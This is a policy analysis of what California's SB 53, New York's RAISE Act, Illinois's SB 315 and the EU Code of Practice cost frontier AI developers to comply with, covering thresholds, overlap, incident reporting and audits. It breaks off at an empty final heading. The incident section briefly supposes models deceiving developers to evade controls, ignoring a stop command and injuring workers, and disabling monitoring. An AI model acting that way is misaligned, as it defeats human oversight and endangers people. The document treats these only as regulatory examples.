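# What overlapping frontier AI disclosure laws cost developers to comply with

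## The laws, the companies they cover, and what counts as an added cost

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to tell the public and the government how they handle severe risks. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the European Union has a comparable regime under its AI Act. All four require a developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new model, and alert a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Because the laws overlap so much, the added cost of one more is hard to estimate from its text. A developer that already complies with three has done much of the work for the fourth, and may have done some of that work before any law required it.

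### The four regimes

The first of these laws was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework on ten topics, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous and the security of its weights (the numbers that training produces). Developers must issue a transparency report with each new model, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General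 can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's duties nearly word for word, but it shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires large developers to register and share the regulator's running costs. An office within the Department of Financial Services administers the act. The Attorney General enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and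 $3 million for later ones. On November 17, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6 or 7, 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) gives the earlier date, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the later one. The law's new requirement is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Under the enacted text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the duty to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee begins on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 1, 2028. Any cost estimate for 2027 will therefore leave out what is probably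 the most expensive part. The state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security runs the scheme, and only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties, which match New York's.

In Europe, the AI Act has imposed duties since August 2025 on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The EU Code (here, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice) is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act some other way, so it still has compliance costs. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the regime. Signers commit to adopting a safety framework, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents by deadlines that vary with severity. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the think tank CSIS, compares the state laws with the EU Code and finds that the European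 regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

No federal statute of this kind is in force in the United States. As of November 4, 2026, the public laws of the sitting Congress contained no general rules for private AI systems, according to 張 (2026) in the Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. In June, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September Senate draft would also displace state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Either bill would change the sums below, though perhaps by less than its supporters hope. Dunne points out that the House draft has its own disclosure and third-party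 audit duties, so developers would still bear part of the cost under federal law.

### Who has to comply

All three states use the same two thresholds to decide which companies their laws cover. The first is computing power. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold months after its first version was built. In 2025 the explainer *SB 53 FAQs* put the cost of a training run this large in the high tens of millions of dollars.

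The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, Google DeepMind qualifies through Alphabet's revenue, whatever it earns itself. A fast-growing start-up can have up to a year after passing $500 million before the heavier duties apply, since the test uses the previous year's revenue.

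Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have few duties. They must publish a transparency report with each model, but it need only contain seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the forms of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, respect protections for whistleblowers. They do not need a framework, summaries of risk assessments, registration or an audit. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* combines the reporting requirements for large and smaller developers and says every frontier developer must summarise its risk assessments, but the statute requires this only of large ones. The main civil-penalty sections of all three acts name only large developers, so a smaller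 one can break the publication rules without facing those fines. This makes its compliance cost small and, to a degree, optional.

How many companies does all this catch today? Nobody has published an authoritative count. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) observes that neither the RAISE Act nor the state's announcement of its registration portal names a single company. The sources that do offer names disagree:

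- *SB 53 FAQs* found only two, OpenAI and xAI. It worked from an earlier draft of the bill with a $100 million revenue test, and it counted only models publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations.
- 張 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, "and other giants" in translation, without saying which models qualify them. xAI is missing.
- The accounting firm KPMG, in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated its comparison in August and says that only a few companies and models may meet both tests.

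The counts of two and "a few" differ largely because they were made at different times and from different evidence. Developers rarely disclose training compute, so a count of confirmed cases will be too low, and a journalist's list of obvious names may be too long. Together, the lists include five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft is a plausible sixth. Its revenue is far above the threshold, and CSIS reports that it has agreed to let the federal government test its models before release, as have all of the five except Meta. It is less clear whether Microsoft has trained a model of its own using more than 10^26 operations. A few other technology groups, including Chinese ones, have the revenue and may have the compute, and the New York law applies to any qualifying model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Five to ten large frontier developers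 seems a fair estimate for late 2026. A loose upper limit is 20, the number of companies that signed the voluntary Seoul safety commitments in 2024, some of which are far below the threshold.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027, and the state must publish a list of those that do. The list should provide better data, though it will still depend on companies identifying themselves.

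Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $500 million, the revenue threshold, in under three days. A company just over the threshold has far less revenue than Anthropic but faces the same framework, registration and audit requirements. Averages across covered companies hide this difference in size.

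The number of models will grow faster than the number of companies. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by April 2025, and forecast a median of 81 by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 45 to 148). They assumed that the total computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of one analyst's 3.4-fold estimate and the historical rate of 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They then assigned 30 to 40 percent of that total to training models for release, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. A legal note on JD Supra cites a compatible projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

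Kumar and Manning caution that their totals are not counts of regulated models. Some of the 81 will be available only in other countries, notably China, which makes the count too high. But the data cover only "notable" models, and companies that modify someone else's model may have duties too, which could make it too low. The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. About 30 models had passed it by April 2025, and the median forecast for 2028 is 165. Some companies therefore have duties under the EU law but none under the state laws, so overlap between them doesn't affect those companies.

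Compliance costs depend on which duties grow with the number of companies and which grow with the number of models. Each developer writes one framework and, in Illinois, pays for one audit a year. It must also produce a transparency report for every release and every substantially modified version. If ten companies produced all 81 models, each would have about eight releases to report on, plus any substantially modified versions. The thresholds may also change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, although only the legislature can adopt a change.

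### What an added cost is

The incremental cost of a law is the cost of complying with all the laws, minus the cost of complying with all of them except that one. Whatever the developer would do voluntarily belongs in both totals, so it drops out. Write C(S) for the hours a developer spends on this kind of work when the set of laws S applies to it. The incremental cost of law i is then

C(all laws) − C(all laws except i)

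and C(no laws), the hours it would spend if nobody compelled it, is the baseline. For a company that already publishes safety documents the baseline is well above zero.

The choice of method can change the estimate several-fold, as an invented example shows. Suppose a framework good enough for every jurisdiction takes 1,000 hours of work, and each of four jurisdictions requires another 150 hours for its own forms, filings and local legal review. Treating each law as if it stood alone gives 1,150 hours per law, or 4,600 in total. But the developer writes the framework only once, so its actual workload is 1,000 plus four times 150, or 1,600 hours. If it would have spent 800 of the framework hours anyway, because its customers expect a safety document or its own staff want one, the laws together add only 800 hours.

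How those 800 hours divide among the four laws depends on which law is counted first. The first is assigned its own 150 hours plus the 200 shared hours that the developer would not have spent voluntarily, for a total of 350. Each later law adds 150. The European duties came first and the Illinois ones come last, so counting chronologically assigns 350 hours to the European law and 150 to the Illinois law, while counting in reverse swaps those figures.

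| Way of counting | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each law alone, no baseline | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 4,600 |
| In order of start date, above the baseline | 350 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 800 |
| In reverse order, above the baseline | 150 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 800 |
| Average over every possible order | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Remove one law, keep the other three | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 600 |

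The last row uses the definition above, and its total is 200 hours less than the laws jointly require. This gap is expected, because repealing any single law would leave the shared work in place under the other three. The row above it uses an averaging method called the Shapley value, which is economists' usual way to divide the full total among the laws. That method is a convention about fairness and does not predict how many hours any one repeal would save. For deciding whether a fifth state should pass a similar law, the relevant figure is 150 hours. A federal override of the three state laws would save 450 hours, minus whatever the federal law itself requires, because the European duties would still require the shared work.

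The example assumes that a developer does the work common to these laws only once. Dunne thinks that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies extended the EU's data-protection rules to their operations elsewhere. The near-identical wording of the state laws makes that easy. But each of the three state acts says its duties apply in addition to those under any other law. All three provide a way to satisfy some duties through equivalent federal rules, but none does so for compliance with another state's law. A developer can use the same document in all three states, but its lawyers still have to check it against each state's law.

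The overlap itself may also add work. If every pair of laws needed 20 hours of reconciliation, to check that statements to different regulators don't contradict each other, four laws would bring six pairs and 120 extra hours. Removing one law would then save 210 hours instead of 150, and each further law would add more hours than the last. This is the defensible form of the complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules, and the simple example leaves it out by design. The size of the effect depends on how much the laws differ.

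The baseline is harder to estimate than the overlap because nobody can observe it. The legislatures of California and New York both found in their acts that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them do so consistently or in enough detail. Those findings support a baseline above zero but don't establish how high it is. In the example, the laws add 1,600 hours if the developer would have done none of the shared work without them, and 600 if it would have done all of it. Practice from before the laws is the best available guide, but it could lead to an estimate that is too low or too high. Without the laws, a developer might have cut back on disclosure as competition increased, so the laws would add more work than its old documents suggest. Or its voluntary disclosure might have grown anyway, so they would add less.

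Some costs occur only once: the first framework, the first registration, an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, and a procedure for deciding within 72 hours whether an event is reportable. Others recur every year, such as the review of the framework, the regulators' charges and, from 2028, the Illinois audit. Others depend on what the company does, because each release and each incident requires a report. A first-year figure combines all of these, so it will overstate the cost of later years. If the 1,000 hours in the example were spent on a one-off task whose result lasted five years, they would average 200 hours a year, not counting updates.

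The direct costs described so far are staff time, outside lawyers, auditors' fees and payments to the state. Indirect costs, such as legal exposure, are harder to measure and could be larger. Under all three state laws, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework is liable to a penalty, so the Attorney General can sue over what used to be a voluntary promise. The company will therefore want more lawyers to review the framework, even if the text stays the same. For the biggest developers, fines are a small part of this exposure, since $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Litigation and reputational damage are likely to matter more.

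Delay can also be an added cost. A developer has to publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model, so a late report can hold up a launch. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, the 800 added hours in the example cost $160,000. If a new model were to raise Anthropic's revenue by 1 percent, a week's delay would lose the company about $13 million in revenue. A very high estimate of these laws' cost would therefore almost have to come from delay or legal risk, and an estimate that counts delay would have to show that the law caused it. If a developer would have spent that week on its own safety tests anyway, the delay is part of its baseline and not an added cost.

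## Which duties repeat across the laws and which add new work

Comparing each duty in the texts of the four regimes with its counterparts gives a first measure of what each regime adds. Each entry in the table below assumes that a large frontier developer already complies with the other three regimes. "Unchanged" means that the developer can reuse a document or procedure made for those three as it is, though it may still have to send it to another office. "Edits" means that the developer has to adapt the document or procedure. "New" means that nothing made for the other three covers the duty.

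| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Unchanged: ten topics | Edits: same topics, "in detail" | Unchanged: same topics, from 2028 | New: risk tiers, forecasts, unredacted copy to the AI Office |
| Report on each new model | Unchanged: seven items, four summaries | Unchanged: same contents | Edits: summaries must be machine-readable | New: full Model Report to the AI Office, with updates |
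| Incident report | Unchanged: 15 days, one office | Unchanged: 72 hours, one office | Unchanged: 72 hours, two offices | New: 2 to 15 days, then follow-up reports |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Unchanged: quarterly by default | Unchanged: quarterly by default | Unchanged: quarterly by default | No separate filing |
| Registration | None | Edits: statement every two years | Edits: nearly the same statement, every year | New: notice to the Commission under the AI Act |
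| Whistleblower channels | Edits: notice, anonymous channel | None in the act | Edits: notice, anonymous channel | Edits: policy and yearly reminder, as examples of good practice |
| Audit | None | None | New: independent audit every year, from 2028 | New: yearly self-assessment of the framework |
| Record-keeping | Unchanged: 5 years for redacted material | Unchanged: same rule | Edits: longer for audit reports | New: 10 years, with listed technical documents |

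Of the 20 state duties in the table, only the Illinois audit is new to a developer that already complies everywhere else. The other six new entries all belong to the European regime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using the same core template, and the texts of the laws support that description.

The table counts tasks, though, and the statutes contain almost no information on how many hours each task takes. New York's requirement to describe a framework "in detail" and the Illinois audit each count as one entry, yet a lawyer might handle the New York wording in an afternoon while the audit takes several teams weeks. The entries also depend on one another. The New York and Illinois registration entries are each marked "edits" only because the other state also requires registration. A developer registering for the first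 time in January 2027 has to write one of the two statements from scratch.

### Frameworks and transparency reports in the states

The framework covers the same ten topics in all three states: outside standards, thresholds for dangerous abilities, mitigations, reviews before release, outside assessors, updates, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Each state also requires a yearly review. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

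The wording differs in one place. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). A developer with a thorough framework may not need to revise it, but a framework that is only a few pages of principles could cause a problem in New York that it doesn't cause in California.

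The transparency report requirements match even more closely. Every frontier developer must publish seven basic items, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its framework for that model. One report can serve all three states because each requires only that the developer publish it on its own website by the time it releases the model.

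The developer may not need a separate report. All three laws let it publish the required information in a larger document, and they name system cards and model cards as examples. (A system card is the report on a model's abilities, tests and risks that many developers publish at release.) The larger document must still contain everything the law requires, so if a system card leaves out the supported languages or the role of outside evaluators, the developer has to add them. This option doesn't cover the framework or anything that a developer sends to a regulator in confidence.

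Illinois requires the four summaries to be in a machine-readable format. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly puts this requirement in its own paragraph, and the system-card rule covers only the paragraphs that list the contents. A system card that satisfies California and New York might therefore fall short in Illinois if it exists only as a scanned PDF, for example. The act doesn't define "machine-readable", but also publishing the summaries as a web page or structured data file would probably meet the requirement at little cost.

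Developers also have some control over how many of these reports they write. Under the state laws, each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Two companies with the same release schedule could therefore owe different numbers of reports, though each must follow the explanation it published.

### Incident reports

The three states use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident:

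- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The report itself is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description.

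The states set different deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York's amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but the period starts only at reasonable belief. A careful company will start counting at reasonable belief in both states. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

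The EU Code sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm. According to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to trigger the duty. The initial report has to cover seven points, including the chain of events and what the developer recommends the authorities do. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days after that.

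An invented case shows how these rules combine. Suppose a frontier model running the ventilation at a factory in Belgium ignores the operator's command to stop, and two workers are hospitalized with serious injuries. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the developer learns enough to believe that it lost control of the model. By then the model is off and nobody else is in danger. The developer resolves the incident on May 14. None of the three states limits its reporting duty to harm inside its borders, so each state's duty applies as long as the model is also in use in that state.

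| Latest date in 2027 | Report | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| March 4, 9 a.m. | New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| March 4, 9 a.m. | Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| March 16 | California | Office of Emergency Services |
| March 16 | EU, initial | AI Office; national authority where applicable |
| April 13 | EU, first update | Same as the initial EU report |
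| May 11 | EU, second update | Same as the initial EU report |
| July 13 | EU, final | Same as the initial EU report |

The company would send seven reports to as many as six recipients. More than half of the reports come from the European rules, and those are also the longest. The three state reports could use the same few paragraphs. Repealing the Illinois law would remove one report and two recipients, but the company would still have to be ready by Thursday morning because of New York's law. It would gain the 12 extra days only if both states dropped the 72-hour rule. Most of the expense of a 72-hour deadline is keeping people on call who can decide quickly whether an event qualifies, and a developer doesn't have to pay for that separately under each law.

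Small changes to the facts would change which reports the company owes and when. If more workers were still in danger, the company would also have to alert an authority by Tuesday morning. The three states word this duty almost identically and none requires the alert to go to its own regulator, so one call to the Belgian emergency services might satisfy all of them. If the failure had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power station, the European deadline would come first, on Wednesday. If thieves had copied the model's weights without anyone getting hurt, the company would have five days to report the breach to the AI Office. It would probably owe no state reports, because the states count theft only when it results in death or injury. But if a model disabled its developer's monitoring during ordinary internal work and harmed nobody, the developer could have to report the incident in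 all three states, even though it wouldn't clearly fit any of the four European tiers.

All three states can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules then counts as complying with the state's rules to the extent that it follows the federal ones. California and New York apply this only to incident reports, and New York still requires copies of them. Illinois applies it to the whole act, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it does so only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

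### Routine filings, whistleblowers and records

Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default is every three months, or 12 filings a year across the three states, presumably with the same text going to all three each time. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. New York's regulator has to agree to a different schedule, and the Illinois text also refers to its agency's agreement, so a developer that prefers to report twice a year may need permission. Sending the summaries should be easy. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's portal, which accepts both these summaries and incident reports.

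Registration exists only in New York and Illinois. In both states a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the contents:

- the company's legal and trading names;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in the state;
- its major owners;
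- three contacts, one of whom must answer the government's questions.

A private company has to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or who did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to name only holders of 50 percent or more, and will often have none. The Illinois list is the same, except that the office addresses are those in Illinois.

Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Both states also require renewal when a frontier model changes hands or the information in the statement changes materially. A private company raising money could therefore have to file again whenever an investor's stake crosses 5 percent. A late or false statement can cost $1,000 a day in either state. Registered developers also pay a share of the regulator's running costs, which may matter more to some of them than the form.

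In a year without incidents, New York adds four summaries, plus a registration every two years. Illinois adds four summaries, one registration and, from 2028, the audit.

Illinois's internal whistleblower duties are nearly the same as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine counts them among the Illinois law's distinctive features, and they do differ from New York's act, which has no whistleblower section in the New York State Senate's list. Both California and Illinois forbid retaliation against staff who work on critical safety incidents and report a serious danger or a violation. Both also require a notice of rights. Large developers in both states must run an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Illinois adds its own agency to the bodies that staff may contact, so a company that already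 has California's system must revise its notice but doesn't need a second channel. California's law gives employees stronger protection in court. According to the text that AGORA hosts, an employee who wins can recover legal fees, and once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. The EU Code lists a whistleblower policy, a yearly reminder to staff and a ban on retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture.

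Record-keeping follows the same pattern. If a developer redacts a published document, each state requires it to describe and justify the redaction and to keep the original text for five years. Illinois also requires it to keep the full audit report for as long as "a frontier model" is in use, plus five years. Under a literal reading, a company that always has some frontier model in use could never discard an audit report. The legislature probably meant the models that the audit covered, but storage is cheap enough that a company can keep everything.

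### What Illinois requires in 2027 and what it adds in 2028

Only two duties in the enacted Illinois law, the framework and the audit, start in 2028, which agrees with Morrison Foerster's dates. Transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risk and the whistleblower rules have no later date, so they start when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In their opening summary, Latham & Watkins mention "certain obligations" that start in 2028 but name only the audit.

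During 2027 a large developer must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois doesn't yet require it to have a framework. Developers that comply with California's law will use the one they already have, so the extra year probably saves them no money. The delay in the audit requirement does save money.

Latham & Watkins write that the audit has "no analog in California or New York law". The duty starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer did what Section 10 of the act and the developer's own framework require. Section 10 covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, misleading statements and redactions. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, registration or whistleblower channels, which are in other sections. The act also doesn't require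 the auditor to test a model, so the work should be smaller than Morrison Foerster's description of it as a safety audit of frontier models suggests. Still, an auditor can hardly judge whether a company followed its own testing rules without looking closely at the tests.

The auditor's report has to cover several matters:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and an explanation of any material deviation;
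- recommendations for improvement, if there were deviations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance;
- the audit's methods, its personnel and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the audit report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also needs experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. That requirement could leave few firms to choose from, which would affect the price.

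Giving auditors access is likely to take up much of the company's own time. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. It can make auditors work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and bind them to confidentiality. These precautions protect trade secrets, but staff have to prepare a secure room and supervise the visit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. The act requires the company to hire an auditor each year from 2028 but sets no date for finishing the first audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

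Some of the preparation for the Illinois audit overlaps with work the EU Code requires. The Code requires a developer to assess its own framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The assessment must record any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it, which is close to what the Illinois auditor must report. A company could give its auditor the European assessment as a starting point, but it can't submit it in place of the audit because its own staff wrote it.

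### What the European regime adds

The European rules differ from the state laws in the risks they cover. State law covers harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. State law has no category for manipulation. The EU's cyberattack category is also broader because it includes helping people to attack, while state law covers only attacks a model carries out largely by itself. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public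 security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

A longer list of risks means more testing as well as more writing. A developer that has never tested a model's ability to manipulate people has to design the tests, run them and decide what result would be unacceptable. The state laws require developers to describe and summarise their risk assessments, but don't specify how to do them.

The European framework also has to contain things that no state requires. In it, the company must define tiers of risk, explain which are acceptable, list the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also explain what triggers lighter tests during development. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the company gives the AI Office unredacted access to the framework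 and any update within five business days of approving them. Each update includes a log of what changed and why, which could also serve as the justification that the states require.

For each new model, the company also sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model reaches the European market. A state transparency report can be a few pages of summaries, but the Model Report has to include all the relevant evaluation results, how the company ran each test, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also has to cover security measures and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. The company can redact information only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, the company has to update the report at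 least every six months, unless the model's abilities, behaviour and uses have stayed the same, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one, so the paperwork needn't delay a launch by much.

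The EU Code requires less publication than the state laws do. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that complied only with the Code might have kept much of its work confidential, and California's law would require it to prepare public versions. Once a company has prepared these for one state, the other two states' laws add almost no publication work.

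The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, which may explain why the rules are so demanding.

### Whether small differences are expensive

Near-identical laws could still be costly to follow because lawyers have to review small differences in wording. When two legislatures use different words, a court may conclude that they meant different things. A developer can't assume that "in detail" adds nothing until a lawyer has considered what it might mean in New York. Illinois exempts models that a developer shares for "researching, developing, or evaluating", while California and New York omit "researching", which raises the question of whether a model shared with a university for research counts as released in those two states. The answer is probably the same in most cases, but someone has to work it out,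 write it down and defend it if a regulator disagrees. Definitions can differ even within one law. California's whistleblower rules count the theft of weights that leads only to property damage as a critical safety incident, but its reporting rules don't.

The laws can also diverge over time. New York's regulator can add reporting and publication requirements, including rules on what developers must disclose after an incident. A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed on May 15 would set minimum standards for frameworks. State agencies in California and Illinois will recommend changes every year. A comparison of the laws may be out of date within a year, so part of the compliance cost recurs even if a developer doesn't change its models.

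The usual reply is that developers can write everything once, to the strictest rule, as Dunne expects. A developer can describe its framework in New York's level of detail, publish summaries in the format Illinois requires, prepare for a 72-hour deadline everywhere and keep records for the longest period. This works when requirements differ in degree, because meeting the stricter one also meets the looser one. In the example above, treating university access as a release satisfies all three states. Some evidence suggests that companies can do this with frameworks too. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted an example framework that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53 and marks which rules its parts come from. Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for Illinois to start by listing the documents they made for California and New York. Official forms may also help.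 The European Commission published a template for serious-incident reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

None of this evidence measures time, but the reply seems mostly right for the three state laws. It works less well where duties differ in kind. A developer that writes a more detailed framework still has to register in Illinois, get an independent auditor's signature and send a report to a second office.

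Writing a single public framework to the strictest rule can also add to a company's legal exposure. If the framework includes European commitments, American attorneys general may have more promises to enforce. The company would have a decent argument that the state laws cover only the parts about catastrophic risk, and so don't cover a promise about manipulation. Cautious lawyers may still prefer to put the European material in a separate annex, which the company would then have to keep consistent with the main document.

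## What developers already published before they had to

Seven leading developers had published safety frameworks by the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025, including these seven. An estimate of their compliance costs is therefore too high if it includes the full cost of writing a framework from scratch. The size of the overestimate depends on what each company's framework already contained, which varied a lot.

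### Frameworks and system cards before 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and revised it three times by May 2025, according to the version history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI had its own by the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs after the summit. Although nobody could enforce the promise, 12 of the 20 companies published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without one, including the French company Mistral, and two more, IBM and Samsung, that published something narrower.

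Developers have published system cards less consistently. OpenAI says it has published them with major releases for years, and Anthropic has done the same. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon attached model cards or technical reports to at least some of their releases. The clearest lapse was xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

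Most of what SB 53 requires in a transparency report is trivial for a company that already writes system cards. Within an hour, a product team could fill in the basic items that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists. The summaries on catastrophic risk are harder. Anthropic's system cards already described its safety evaluations and risk assessments. Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in its framework that it aimed to inform governments about dangerous models, but it didn't commit to publishing its test results. The law firm ZwillGen warns that developers may need to update their existing model cards and safety protocols to reach the level of detail in SB 53.

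The frameworks came close to covering all ten of the law's topics. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has sections on danger thresholds, safeguards, security controls, internal governance, outside participation and the internal use of models. It has no section on responding to incidents or on outside standards, both of which California requires.

A company may also publish a framework that it doesn't yet fully follow. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, based on companies' survey answers. It describes implementation as in progress at OpenAI and undetermined at Google DeepMind and Meta. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, so a company that didn't fully follow its framework still had work to do in 2026, even if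 the text already met the law.

### What the scoring studies measured

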